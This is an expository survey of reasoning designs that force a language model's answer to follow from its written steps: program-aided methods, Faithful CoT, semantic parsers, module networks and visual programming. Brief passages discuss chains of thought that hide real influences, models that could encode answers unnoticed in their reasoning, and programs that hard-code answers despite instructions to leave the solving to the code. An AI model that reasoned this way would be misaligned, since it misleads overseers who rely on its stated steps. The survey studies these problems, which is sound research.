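# Reasoning designs that make a language model's answer follow from its stated steps

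## What it means for an answer to follow from its steps

A large language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. Such a model tends to do better on questions that take several steps when it writes out some working before its answer. This working is usually called a chain of thought. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) describes it as a series of intermediate steps leading to the answer, which can show a reader how the model might have got there. The paper adds that a full account of the computations behind an answer remains an open question.

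In an ordinary chain of thought, the steps come before the answer, but nothing forces the answer to depend on them. Some systems force this dependence by having the model write its steps in a form that another mechanism can carry out, such as a program or a set of logical statements, and using that mechanism's output as the answer. Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, call this kind of design faithful by construction.

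People wanted such designs partly because chains of thought often left out things that influenced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces this pattern through several lines of experiment. People also hoped to use process supervision, which means training or judging a model by its steps, whereas outcome supervision looks only at the final result. Process supervision is of little use if the steps don't affect the result.

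### One problem, answered twice

*PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) uses a school math problem to show the difference. A bakery bakes 200 loaves, sells 93 in the morning and 39 in the afternoon, and gets 6 unsold loaves back from a grocery store. How many loaves does the bakery have left?

The printed chain of thought adds 93 and 39 to get 132, mentions the returned loaves, calculates 200 − 132 − 6, and ends with 62. The arithmetic is correct, but the model subtracts the returned loaves when it should add them, which would give the right answer of 74.

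In the method that Gao and colleagues propose, the model writes a program and stops there. (The worked examples in its prompt contain no final answers, so it has no pattern to follow for stating one.) A program for the bakery would run something like this:

```
baked = 200
sold_morning = 93
sold_afternoon = 39
returned = 6
answer = baked - sold_morning - sold_afternoon + returned
```

A Python interpreter runs these lines and gets 74. If somebody changes 39 to 49 before the program runs, the output is always 64. If they make the same change in the chain of thought and let the model continue from there, the answer may vary. The model may use the altered figure and write 52. It may also write 62, since the original question is still in its context, or it may write 74. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that miscalculates the hypotenuse of a triangle as 16 and later uses the correct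 length, 13, without mentioning the change, so a reader who followed the written steps would not reach the model's answer.

Some edits to a program don't change its answer. The interpreter skips comments, and swapping the two sales figures still gives 74. But the answer is a function of the program, so if two runs give different answers, the two programs must differ in something they compute. This is not true of the chain of thought.

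### Three stages and a formula

The step writer is the model, or the call to a model, that turns the question into steps. The executor computes a result from those steps, and the reporter turns that result into the answer the user sees. In the bakery example, the step writer is the language model, the executor is the Python interpreter, and the reporter only has to print a number. *Logic-LM* (2023), a system for logic puzzles, has the same three parts. A language model translates the puzzle into a symbolic language, a deterministic solver derives the result, and a "result interpreter", which can be a fixed rule or another language model, translates the result back into English.

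Write q for the question, z for the steps, a for the answer and E for the executor. If the reporter only passes the result along, the probability that the system gives the answer a is

P(a | q) = Σ_z P(z | q) · 1[a = E(z)]

The sum runs over every set of steps the model might write. P(z | q) is the probability that the model writes z given q, and the bracketed term is 1 if running z yields a and 0 otherwise. Suppose that, in ten attempts at the bakery problem, the model writes the program above in seven, subtracts the returned loaves in two, and leaves them out in one. The system then answers 74 with probability 0.7, 62 with probability 0.2 and 68 with probability 0.1. The question appears only in the first factor, so it influences the answer only by affecting which program the model writes.

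The formula predates chains of thought. Guu, Pasupat and colleagues (2017) wrote it down in *From Language to Programs* for systems that turn commands into programs. Their programs moved people around a miniature world, so the executor also needed their starting positions as input. Other executors query a database. In such cases the formula holds for a given state of the data.

For a chain of thought, Dohan, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Language Model Cascades*, give the corresponding sum:

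P(a | q) = Σ_z P(z | q) · P(a | q, z)

The difference is the q in the last factor. The model can still see the question when it writes the answer, and it learns in training how much weight to give the question and how much to give its own steps. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) defines the two extremes. In perfect stepwise reasoning the answer depends only on the written step, and in perfect skip-step reasoning it depends only on the question. To tell them apart, one has to pair a question with a step that does not belong to it and see which of the two the answer follows, because in normal use the step and the question usually lead to the same answer.

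### When the executor or the reporter is a model

An interpreter returns the same result for the same program. Many designs write their steps in ordinary language, so they use a second call to a language model as the executor instead of an interpreter. The bracketed term then becomes a probability, P(a | z). The executor is still not given the question, which helps, but the same steps may now produce different answers, and the executor's training can affect them. It may make a bad inference, or it may infer the question from the steps and give a memorized answer.

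In *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models*, Creswell and Shanahan (2022) built a system in which one model selects facts and another draws an inference from them. They withheld the question from the second model so that it could not skip the reasoning and guess the answer. They guarantee that the reasoning is valid only on the assumption that the second model makes correct inferences.

Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, go further and have a model answer from free-form reasoning of limited length, with the question removed. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, rose from 19.6% to 57.1% after training under this restriction. Averaged over the tasks tested, the restricted models came within about three to four percentage points of models that could look back at the question. Corrupting the reasoning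 also hurt the restricted models more, as expected if they relied on it more. A model could still, in principle, encode the answer in its reasoning in a way no reader would notice. Viteri and colleagues argue that training discourages this in practice, partly through a penalty for drifting away from the original model's way of writing, but the design itself does not rule it out.

The guarantee also weakens if the reporter sees the question again, because the last factor becomes P(a | E(z), q), which restores the dependence on q that the design had removed. Suppose the bakery program has the wrong sign and the interpreter returns 62. The reporter may notice the mistake and tell the user 74. The user is better off, but the answer no longer follows from the steps. The reporter could also replace a correct result with a wrong one.

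It is harder to judge whether an answer follows from its steps when the last stage receives only part of the question. For multiple-choice questions, Creswell and Shanahan give the last stage the final inference and the list of choices, and it picks the choice that matches best. They regard the choices alone as too little to answer from, but one of their own examples makes this doubtful. It asks how to reduce air traffic congestion at a busy airport, and the choices include building more runways and giving pilots feedback on their performance. Many people could pick the intended answer from the list without the inference. On a true-or-false dataset, the last stage receives the question itself. Their defence is better there, because every statement in the dataset also occurs in negated form, so a model that used only the question would be right half the time.

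### Four properties that can come apart

Saying that a system "reasons well" may mean that its steps are valid, that they represent the question accurately, that its answer is correct, or that the steps are the model's actual reasons for the answer. A system can have any one of these properties without the others, so each needs its own test.

Creswell and Shanahan call a chain of steps connected if everything each step relies on comes from the given facts or an earlier conclusion. They call a connected chain valid if each conclusion also follows logically from what its step relies on. The calculation 200 − 132 − 6 = 62 is valid in this sense if one assumes that returned loaves should be subtracted from the total.

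They are not subtracted from the total, so the steps misrepresent the question. A program with the same wrong sign would run without an error and print 62. The mistake is in the formalization, the translation of ordinary language into code or logic, and an interpreter cannot detect it because it does not have access to the question. A related failure occurs when the model fills in facts from memory. *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* describes a model that had to determine whether Karachi was part of Alexander the Great's success. The steps before its answer, "True", included the question of which countries are in Pakistan and the reply that Pakistan includes Pakistan, Afghanistan and India.

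StrategyQA counts "True" as the correct answer to the Karachi question, so a correct answer proves little about the steps before it. Human raters in the same study read only chains that had ended in correct answers. They judged more than 90% of the chains for math word problems entirely correct. For StrategyQA the figure was 66.7%, though some of the rejected chains were sound. StrategyQA has only true-or-false questions, so a chain with bad steps has a fair chance of reaching the correct answer. Guu and colleagues call a program that gives the right output for the wrong reason a spurious program. In one of their examples, the command is to move the man in the yellow hat to the left of the woman in blue. A program that moves whoever wears a red shirt to position 1 happens to produce the same scene. Each training example was a sequence of five commands, and they found on average at least 1,600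 programs per example that gave the right final result, nearly all of them spurious. Their system received a reward of 1 for a right result and 0 for any other. This is outcome supervision, and it rewards a spurious program as much as a correct one. Creswell and Shanahan used process supervision, training each part of their system on individual worked steps and never on the accuracy of the final answer.

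Most discussions of faithfulness are about the remaining property. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define a faithful explanation as one that accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's output, as opposed to a plausible explanation, which merely convinces people. Reasoning can be faithful and still be bad. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistently clear association between the unfaithfulness of chains of thought and whether the answers were correct.

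Steps can determine the answer without being the model's reasons for it. A bakery program could consist of the single line `answer = 74`. It would satisfy the formula, because the answer depends on the question only through that line and changing the line changes the answer. But whatever led the model to 74 happened before it wrote the program. Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, looked for such programs in scheduling, planning and logic problems, using models that write a long stretch of private working before the program. The prompts told the models to leave the solving to the program, but in 85% of 2,000 attempts the private working did some of it. Of the 1,791 programs that ran, only 47 simply printed an answer from the working. When that answer was right, checking the output could not distinguish such a program from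 one that had searched for the solution.

### What construction secures

A design can guarantee that the answer follows from the steps, but that guarantee doesn't explain why the model wrote those steps. *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* limits its guarantee to the solving stage and calls the translation stage "still opaque".

The four conditions that Barez and colleagues set for a faithful chain of thought make the division more precise. First, the conclusion must depend causally on the reasoning, which an interpreter guarantees by running the program. Second, each step must matter to the conclusion, which is true of the lines that feed into the result but not of comments and unused variables. Third, the reasoning must be complete, meaning that it discloses every critical influence on the answer. A program fully shows how its output is produced, but it may show nothing about how the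 model got from the question to the program. If a hint in the prompt led the model to write a minus sign, the program contains the minus sign but no trace of the hint. Fourth, the reasoning must be sound, meaning that it meets proper standards such as logical correctness, though they grant that an account of a model's bad reasoning can still be faithful.

Part of the trouble in this literature is that papers use "faithful" in different senses. Creswell and Shanahan use it for computations that mirror logical validity. *Logic-LM* promises faithful reasoning "as long as the problem formulation is correct", so the formulation must represent the question accurately. Under Jacovi and Goldberg's definition, if a solver works through a mistranslated puzzle, the steps it carried out are still a faithful account of how the solver reached the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg also warn that claims of inherent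 interpretability need verification. One can often verify the link from steps to answer by inspecting what reaches the executor and the reporter, but finding out why the model wrote those steps requires experiments.

Designs that follow the three-stage scheme differ mainly in the form of the steps and in what executes them. Semantic parsers, the oldest, turn a sentence into a query or command. Neural module networks assemble small neural networks into a layout that fits the question. In later systems, a language model writes code for an interpreter or logic for a solver, and the solver derives consequences or finds values that satisfy the stated conditions. Others alternate between selecting facts and inferring from them. In factored decomposition, the steps are subquestions, and separate calls to a model answer them. *Iterated Decomposition* (2023) includes recursive question answering,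 where subquestions can have their own subquestions, among the programs that people compose out of language models. In other systems, the steps form a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small trusted program accepts the proof only if every step is valid.

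## Early designs: semantic parsers and neural module networks

A semantic parser is a program that translates a sentence into a logical form, a formal expression that a computer can evaluate against a database or a table. The result is the answer. The parser writes the steps, and ordinary database software executes them.

Early parsers relied on handwritten rules. In *Learning to Parse Database Queries Using Inductive Logic Programming*, Zelle and Mooney (1996) instead trained a system called Chill on English sentences paired with database queries. According to the University of Texas at Austin, where the project was based, Chill learned control rules for a shift-reduce parser, which reads a sentence piece by piece. At each step, the rules determine whether the parser reads on or combines what it already has. Chill's parsers did better than an existing handwritten one on questions about US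 geography.

Only someone who knows the query language can write such training data. Later researchers therefore trained parsers on questions paired only with answers, which anyone who can read a table can supply. The parser had to find the query itself.

### Several programs for one table cell

Pasupat and Liang (2016), in *Inferring Logical Forms From Denotations*, work through a question about this table of race results:

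| Year | Position | Venue | Time | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 2nd | Hungary | 47.12 | 400m |
| 2003 | 1st | Finland | 46.69 | 400m |
| 2005 | 11th | Germany | 46.62 | 400m |
| 2007 | 1st | Thailand | 182.05 | relay |
| 2008 | 7th | China | 180.32 | relay |

One correct logical form for the question "Where did the last 1st place finish occur?" is `R[Venue].argmax(Position.1st, Index)`. The computer evaluates it from the inside out. `Position.1st` selects the rows for 2003 and 2007, `argmax` with `Index` keeps the one further down the table, and `R[Venue]` looks up its venue, Thailand.

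A parser that learns from answers receives only the word "Thailand", but many other programs return the same answer. One picks the 1st-place row with the longest time, another picks the first relay, and a third subtracts one from the year in the last row and looks up the venue for 2007. These are spurious programs, and the original table alone is not enough to tell them from the correct one.

Running the programs on a different table can expose those that reached the right answer by the wrong steps. Pasupat and Liang generated "fictitious worlds" by resampling the cells within each column, while keeping sorted columns sorted and retaining anything the question mentioned. In one of these tables, the 1st places are Germany in 2003, with a time of 180.32, and China in 2005, with a time of 47.12, and the first relay is now in Finland.

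| Program | Original table | Altered table |
|---|---|---|
| Venue of the last 1st place | Thailand | China |
| Venue of the 1st place with the longest time | Thailand | Germany |
| Venue of the first relay | Thailand | Finland |

Somebody still has to say that China is the right answer for the altered table, and people's time is limited. Pasupat and Liang made 30 altered tables per question, put programs that agreed on all 30 into one group, and chose five tables to show to crowd workers. They chose the five that would leave the least uncertainty about which group was correct:

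H = (1/|Q|) Σ_t |F_t| log |F_t|

Here Q is the set of groups, and F_t is the set of groups that give the list of answers t on the five tables. If there are eight groups, tables that split them into four pairs leave one bit of uncertainty, while tables that separate one group from the other seven leave about 2.5 bits on average.

They tested this on the training part of WikiTableQuestions, which has 14,152 questions about Wikipedia tables. Their search found about 25,000 programs per question that returned the right answer. Merging partial programs that returned the same thing made the search feasible. On a hand-annotated sample, the search found the annotated program for 76% of questions, compared with 53.5% for an earlier system. The crowd workers' answers then eliminated 92.1% of the spurious programs, but this figure leaves out the questions where the answers eliminated every program (11.3%)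 or the correct group (9%). Workers made mistakes, and some altered tables made no sense, such as those where people died before they were born. The 8% of spurious programs that survived may still be many when a question starts with thousands.

### Why training on answers favours spurious programs

Guu and colleagues, whose parser moved people around a miniature world, explain why a parser often fails to discard spurious programs by itself, even as it sees more examples. An untrained model chooses more or less evenly at each step, so short programs start out far more probable than long ones, and a short program that happens to work is often spurious. Training then explores the programs to which the model already assigns high probability. If it finds a spurious program early, that program becomes even more probable, and training may never find the correct one.

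Training can still favor a spurious program when the search also finds the correct one. In standard reinforcement learning, a successful program's share of the update is proportional to its current probability. If the spurious program is 100 times as probable as the correct one, it gets about 99% of the update, although both receive the same reward.

Guu and colleagues' method, RANDOMER, changes both parts of the process. It adds random choices to the search, and it flattens the weights that successful programs receive:

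q_β(z) = q(z)^β / Σ_z′ q(z′)^β

Here q(z) is the probability of program z among those that gave the right result. With β = 1 the weights don't change. With β = 0.5 the ratio of 100 to 1 becomes 10 to 1, and with β = 0 every successful program counts equally.

On the task with hats and shirts, the method got the final scene right after five commands in 46.2% of test cases, compared with 32.5% and 33.9% for two standard training methods. On a task with simpler programs, it had no advantage (37.1%, against 37.3% for reinforcement learning). What the parsers learned may matter more than the scores. For a command about a man in a purple shirt and red hat, a parser trained with one of the standard methods put 88.7% of its probability on a program that moves the second person to position 2. On new test commands, that parser referred to people only by their position and never by their clothes.

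Equal weights still reward spurious programs. Guu and colleagues expect training to favor the correct programs because they are consistent. "Yellow hat" has the same translation in every example, while the accidents that make spurious programs work vary between examples and may cancel out. This depends on the accidents being unsystematic. Altered tables are a stronger remedy because they add new information, but someone has to supply the answers.

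### Networks assembled from modules

A semantic parser needs structured data to query, which a photograph doesn't provide. *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks* (Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2015) replaced the database operations with small neural networks called modules. A conventional parser and a few rules turn the question into a layout, which specifies the modules and how they connect. The modules mostly pass each other attention maps, which assign a weight to each region of the image.

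For the question "Is there a red shape above a circle?", one module marks the red shapes and another marks the circles. A third shifts the circle marks upwards, a fourth keeps the regions marked on both maps, and the last checks whether any regions remain. On a set of such questions about simple coloured shapes, the network was right 90.6% of the time. Always giving the more common answer would have scored 63%.

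All the modules, including the circle module, start untrained and learn together from the final answers, so Andreas and colleagues call their labels "a notational convenience". They looked at the attention maps for the shapes and found that the modules behaved as expected. On photographs, though, their full system combined the modules' prediction with that of a separate network that read the question, partly so that it could guess "brown" for the colour of a bear. The layout did not show the separate network's contribution. The combination scored 54.8% on VQA, a large set of questions about photographs. The modules alone scored 42.7%, less than the 48.8% of a network that saw only the question.

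Hu, Andreas and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to Reason*, trained a network to write the layout too. One of their questions is how many other things are the same size as a green matte ball, and a suitable layout is `count(relocate(find()))`. The `find` module receives image features and the words for the ball, and produces an attention map that highlights the ball. The `relocate` module takes that map and the word "size", and shifts the attention to the other objects of the same size. The `count` module receives only this second map, without the image or the words, and converts it into a score for each possible answer. The correct answer, 4, gets the highest score.

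Each module gets its words as a weighted average over the whole question:

x = Σ_i α_i w_i

where w_i is a vector for the i-th word and α_i is the weight that the layout network gives it for this module. The weights are learned, and nothing confines `find` to the words for the object. In another example, a `find` module that should have located a metallic red thing also gave weight to "right", which belonged to the next step. Hu and colleagues suggest that the model was starting its search in the left half of the image because a later module would look to the right of whatever it found. That may be a sensible strategy, but it is not what "find the metallic red thing" means.

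Learning layouts and modules together from answers is hard. In *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning*, Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues (2017) point out that the step writer has to choose functions before the modules have learned what those functions mean, while the modules have to produce right answers from programs that may not match the question. On CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes with long questions, Hu and colleagues' system scored 69.0% when it learned without example layouts. It scored close to chance on questions about whether two objects shared a colour, size, shape or material. It reached 83.7% when it first imitated layouts derived from CLEVR's annotations and then searched for better ones.

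Johnson and colleagues did better with example programs. Their accuracy was 88.6% with 9,000 programs, 95.4% with 18,000 and 96.9% with all 700,000, compared with 92.6% for people. Except for the module that reads in the image, their modules had generic designs that differed only in whether they took one input or two. A function's name therefore determined which module the network used, but not how that module should work.

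### Testing modules against their names

Hardly anyone had checked systematically whether trained modules did what their names suggested. Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, tested this on NLVR2, where the system judges whether a sentence about two photographs is true, and DROP, where it answers questions about a passage of text. They used correct programs so that parsing errors would not be mistaken for module errors.

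For 536 NLVR2 examples, experts drew boxes around what each module should select. Each module assigns a probability to every box proposed by an object detector. Subramanian and colleagues counted a box as selected if its probability exceeded one half, and as correct if it overlapped enough with an expert's box. They measured the match with the F1 score, which is high only when a module selects most of the right boxes and few wrong ones. The best possible score was 0.89 because the detector sometimes proposed no suitable box.

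| System on NLVR2 | Accuracy | Module F1 |
|---|---|---|
| No modules | 71.7% | – |
| Modules, with a flexible `count` | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| `count` only adds up probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| `count` also allows for overlapping boxes | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| The same, each module's words encoded separately | 67.3% | 0.33 |
| The same, `find` and `filter` pretrained instead | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| Separate encoding and pretraining together | 68.7% | 0.47 |

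The most accurate module network had almost meaningless intermediate results. Its `count` module received the image features as input, so it could perform the tasks of the modules below it. In one example, `find` gave meaningless probabilities to most boxes, but `count` still output the correct number, three. Without the image features, `count` would have to compute the number from `find`'s output.

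One module can also do another's work because modern text encoders adjust each word's representation to its context. The vector for "car" in "red car" may already encode redness, so `find` may return only red cars and leave `filter` with nothing to do. In another case, `find` missed every llama in a picture, apparently because it was searching for llamas that were eating. Encoding each module's words without the rest of the sentence fixed this case. The pretraining used another dataset, whose labelled boxes showed `find` and `filter` what to select. Together, the two changes brought F1 to 0.47, but accuracy was 2.5 points lower than with the flexible `count`.

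On DROP, annotators marked the text that each module should select in 215 questions. The module score measured how far the modules' probabilities departed from these annotations, so lower is better. Training some modules on heuristically labelled intermediate outputs improved the module score from 11.2 to 6.5 and slightly raised the answer score, from 65.3 to 65.7 on DROP's own scale. Without the modules for sorting and comparing, the module score was 8.4, because `find` then had to pick out the longest touchdown by itself instead of selecting all the touchdowns. Subramanian and colleagues also tried a module that could skip the program and extract an answer directly. In a version trained without example programs, removing that module improved the module score from 9.5 to 6.9 but lowered the answer score from 63.5 to 60.8.

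The NLVR2 scores depend on the method of averaging. When every use of a module counts separately, the worst and best module networks score 0.39 and 0.55 instead of 0.11 and 0.47. The measure also doesn't distinguish a module that does a different job from one that tries to do its own and fails. `find` scored 0.71 for dogs, which are common in NLVR2, but 0.05 for safety pins, which seems more like poor object recognition than a hidden division of labour between modules. However, poor recognition is a hard way to explain the results for the flexible `count` and the llamas.

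More faithful modules did not always generalize better. On NLVR2, the least faithful of three networks tended to do best on unfamiliar combinations of modules. But on DROP, supervising the modules raised a network's score from 32.3 to 78.3 when Subramanian and colleagues trained it on questions about maxima and tested it on minima, with similar splits for comparison questions.

A semantic parser's operations have fixed meanings before training starts, whereas a module network learns its operations during training. When the network is trained on answers, its modules can divide the work in any way that gets the answers right. The layout determines which module feeds which, but not what each one computes, so a reader who assumes that `find[dogs]` has located the dogs is relying on the name.

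### Code that calls pretrained models

One way to make each module perform its intended task is to use models already trained for that task. In *Text Modular Networks*, Khot, Khashabi and colleagues (2020) trained a question generator to break a hard question into simpler ones that existing question-answering models could handle. The intermediate results are questions and answers in English, so a person can check them without interpreting an attention map.

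For image tasks, *Visual Programming* (Gupta and Kembhavi, 2022) gives the language model GPT-3 a few example instructions with matching programs, and GPT-3 then writes new programs that call vision models. The system, VisProg, needs no task-specific training and displays the intermediate outputs as a "visual rationale". *ViperGPT* (Surís, Menon and Vondrick, 2023) does something similar in Python. Because these components aren't trained jointly on answers, an object detector can't learn to do the counting itself, though it can still be wrong about what is in the picture.

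Most errors now seem to come from the models that carry out a program's steps. *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs* (2025) reports a manual check of VisProg on 100 examples from each of three datasets, in which the vision models caused most errors and the programs very few. One question was whether a picture contained a laptop or a chair made of plastic. The program correctly checked each object in turn, but the vision model gave "no" a score of 0.69 for the laptop, which was plastic, and the final answer was wrong. If the chair had also been plastic and the model had classified it correctly, the final answer would have been right and the mistake about the laptop would have gone unnoticed.

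*Benchmarking Multimodal CoT Reward Model Stepwise by Visual Program* (2025) examines the steps themselves by running visual programs, recording the intermediate values, and labeling each block of code for relevance, logic, and whether the vision models identified things correctly. The relevance label is the weakest, because a block passes if it runs without an error. *Beyond NL2Code* (2026), a survey of systems that combine code and images, warns that a call to a vision tool can run and have the right format without providing any evidence that bears on the question.

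## Programs run by an interpreter

In VisProg and ViperGPT, the program's steps are carried out by vision models, which can make mistakes. For a word problem about prices or ages, a Python interpreter can carry out every step, and it makes no mistakes in ordinary arithmetic. Three systems that use an interpreter this way appeared between November 2022 and January 2023. The first two aimed mainly at accurate answers, and the third at written steps that show how the answer was actually produced.

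### From question to program to answer

Gao and colleagues call their system PAL, for program-aided language models. Its prompt contains a few questions, each followed by a program, and ends with the new question. In one of the examples, Olivia has $23 and buys five bagels at $3 each, and the question is how much money she has left. The program looks roughly like this:

```
money_at_start = 23
bagels = 5
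price_per_bagel = 3
money_spent = bagels * price_per_bagel
answer = money_at_start - money_spent
```

Python runs the model's program for the new question once. The system then returns the value of `answer`, which is 8 in the Olivia example, without passing it back to the model.

Variable names and comments in the example programs affect how well the model writes its own programs, even though they don't change what Python computes. On math problems, replacing the variable names in the prompt with single letters lowered PAL's accuracy from 71.8% to 59.0%, below the 63.1% for a chain of thought. Adding comments that explained the letters brought accuracy back up to 69.0%.

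Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022) developed a very similar method at almost the same time, in *Program of Thoughts Prompting*. Their prompt either includes four to eight examples or has none and only instructs the model to write a program. The programs can use SymPy, a Python library for algebra, so the model can write an equation with an unknown and have the library solve it. One of their problems leads to a cubic equation for an interest rate. Another needs a calculation repeated 50 times, which takes a few lines of Python. A model that worked through it in prose and got each addition right 90% of the time would get all 50 right less than 1% of the time.

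Both groups mainly used Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code. The table also includes some of Chen and colleagues' results with GPT-4. FinQA consists of questions about financial tables and text.

| Problems | Source | Model | Chain of thought | Program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Gao and colleagues | Codex | 65.6% | 72.0% |
| GSM8K with enlarged numbers | Gao and colleagues | Codex | 23.1% | 61.2% |
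| GSM8K | Chen and colleagues | Codex | 63.1% | 71.6% |
| FinQA | Chen and colleagues | Codex | 40.4% | 64.5% |
| GSM8K | Chen and colleagues | GPT-4 | 92.0% | 97.2% |
| FinQA | Chen and colleagues | GPT-4 | 58.2% | 74.0% |

Chen and colleagues attribute the large gain on FinQA mainly to avoiding Codex's mistakes with large numbers, often in the millions. It is less clear how much of the gain on GSM8K comes from better arithmetic. When they used a calculator to correct the sums in Codex's chains of thought, accuracy rose only from 63.1% to 65.4%. However, they attribute this small rise partly to the calculator step, which often missed sums it should have corrected.

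The method also needs a model that can write code. With text-davinci-001, an early OpenAI model, PAL solved 8.6% of GSM8K problems, while a chain of thought solved 26.5%. With its successor, text-davinci-002, PAL solved 65.8% and a chain of thought 46.9%.

### Enlarged numbers and a missing interpreter

About half the numbers in GSM8K are whole numbers from 0 to 8. To test larger numbers, Gao and colleagues made GSM-HARD by replacing one number in each question with a random number of up to seven digits. Codex's accuracy with a chain of thought fell from 65.6% to 23.1%, while PAL's fell from 72.0% to 61.2%. The researchers then compared 25 pairs of chains of thought, each pair answering the same question with small and with large numbers. The reasoning was nearly identical in 16 pairs, so the main problem was arithmetic.

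The answers to GSM-HARD came mostly from PAL itself. If PAL had solved the original question, Gao and colleagues put the new number into its program, ran it again, and used the output as the official answer. For the rest, they sampled more programs until one solved the original, and they worked out the last 50 answers by hand. A program that had solved the original by luck would have produced a wrong official answer, and PAL could later have got credit for repeating the mistake. They checked 25 programs and found no such case, so a large distortion is unlikely, but a small one could have gone unnoticed. Some of the questions also stopped making sense, such as one that describes a bumper car rink with 75 cars, 9,318,738 of them red, and asks how many are yellow.

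Gao and colleagues also tested PAL without the interpreter, so Codex had to write the program and then state the result itself. Its accuracy on GSM8K dropped from 72.0% to 23.2%, barely above the 19.7% it achieved with no steps. They conclude that PAL's benefit comes mostly from the interpreter. But Codex scored 65.6% with an ordinary chain of thought, where it also does its own arithmetic. The likely reason is that a chain of thought records each intermediate number, while a line such as `money_spent = bagels * price_per_bagel` doesn't, so a model without an interpreter has to do the whole calculation at once at the end.

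### Subquestions beside the code

*Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* describes the third system, Faithful CoT. Its model writes subquestions in English as comments, and below each one the code that answers it. Each comment also records which earlier subquestions it depends on and which words in the problem support it. One problem says that Royce takes 40 minutes more than double Rob's time to shingle a house and that Rob takes 2 hours. It asks how many minutes Royce takes. Slightly shortened, the model's output is:

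```
# 1. How many minutes does Rob take?
#    (independent; support: "Rob takes 2 hours")
minutes_rob = 2 * 60
# 2. How many minutes does Royce take?
#    (depends on 1; support: "40 minutes more than double Rob")
minutes_royce = minutes_rob * 2 + 40
# 3. Final answer (depends on 2)
answer = minutes_royce
```

Python returns 280. In its chain of thought for the same problem, the model mixed up hours and minutes and answered 120.

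The language of the code varies with the task. To decide whether an apple would sink in water, the model first answers two subquestions in English, about the density of apples and of water. It then rewrites the answers as facts in Datalog, a language for logical rules, and adds a condition for the answer "yes":

```
Has_density("apple", 0.75).
Has_density("water", 1).
Answer() :- Has_density("apple", d1),
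            Has_density("water", d2), d1 > d2.
```

The Datalog interpreter finds that the condition fails, so the answer is no. For a kitchen robot, the model writes in PDDL, a language for planning problems. If a user has spilled a coke and wants the robot to throw it away and bring something to clean with, the model writes only the goal, `(and (at coke trash) (at sponge user))`. A planner then works out the eight actions, from finding the coke to handing over the sponge. For questions about family relationships, the model writes expressions such as `relation(Vincent, Dorothy) = son`, and a small inference engine combines them using rules such as "the son of one's daughter is one's grandson". Solvers for harder logic puzzles work the same way.

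These are the results with Codex on five of the ten datasets, including a version in which Codex has to state the answer without a solver:

| Task | Language | Chain of thought | Faithful CoT | Without the solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School math (GSM8K) | Python | 63.3% | 72.3% | 21.5% |
| Working out dates | Python | 59.9% | 81.6% | 57.9% |
| Family relationships (CLUTRR) | Relational expressions | 48.5% | 58.9% | 40.9% |
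| Kitchen robot (SayCan) | PDDL | 86.4% | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| General knowledge (StrategyQA) | Datalog | 72.5% | 63.0% | – |

The robot task did not need the solver. *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* suggests that this is because each action in the plan corresponds directly to one part of the goal, whereas the answer to a math problem appears only after every line has run. Faithful CoT did worse than a chain of thought on only one of the ten datasets, StrategyQA. On the questions that only the chain of thought got right, 29% of Faithful CoT's errors were in Datalog syntax, probably because Codex had seen little Datalog in training. Many StrategyQA questions are also hard because they require facts that a solver can't supply.

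With GPT-4, Faithful CoT reached 95.0% on GSM8K. That is 30.1 percentage points above the paper's own figure for GPT-4 with a chain of thought (64.9%), but only 3.0 points above the figure Chen and colleagues list (92.0%). Nobody can rerun the main Codex experiments in the same way, because OpenAI withdrew that version of the model from general use in March 2023.

The comments help the reader more than they help the solver. Removing all of them left accuracy on GSM8K almost unchanged, at 72.8%, but accuracy on the family questions fell to 9.3%, perhaps because Codex had never seen that made-up notation and needed the English to use it correctly.

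The comments also don't have to agree with the code. A comment may list subquestion 1 as a dependency while the code below it uses a variable from subquestion 2. Lyu and colleagues tested three rules on the math datasets: subquestions could not depend on each other in a circle, the code had to use every variable its comment listed, and it could use no others. Enforcing all three lowered accuracy by 3.2 to 5.9 percentage points on four of the five datasets. Without such rules, people who don't program must rely on English subquestions that the design does not check.

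### What the guarantee covers

As in the bakery example, the question can affect the answer only through the lines that Python executes, provided that the program gives the same output every time and doesn't call a language model, and that the output reaches the user unaltered. *Lie to Me* (2026), a study of chains of thought in reasoning models, says Faithful CoT has "verifiable faithfulness by construction". This is true of the code's execution but not of the translation that produced the code.

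Two common additions weaken the link between the program and the answer. All three papers also report results from sampling 40 programs and taking the most common output, which raised PAL's accuracy on GSM8K to 80.4%, compared with 78.0% for chains of thought under the same vote. Any program in the majority shows how it got its own output, but not why that output was chosen over the others. For multiple-choice questions, Chen and colleagues pass the program's result back to the model, which picks an option, so the final answer comes from the model rather than the interpreter. In one example, the program finds that two trains meet after 2.05 hours, and the model has to turn this into a time of day.

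Even without such additions, a program can satisfy the guarantee and explain nothing. The one-line bakery program `answer = 74` was an example, and `answer = 8` would do the same for Olivia's bagels. So would this program:

```
# Olivia starts with $23.
# Five bagels at $3 each cost $15.
# 23 - 15 = 8, so she has $8 left.
answer = 8
```

Python ignores comments, so this program runs the same as the bare constant. If the third comment gave the result as 9, the output would still be 8. The comments are an ordinary chain of thought, which the model may or may not have relied on when it wrote the last line. The commented version is more misleading than the bare constant, which obviously contains no reasoning.

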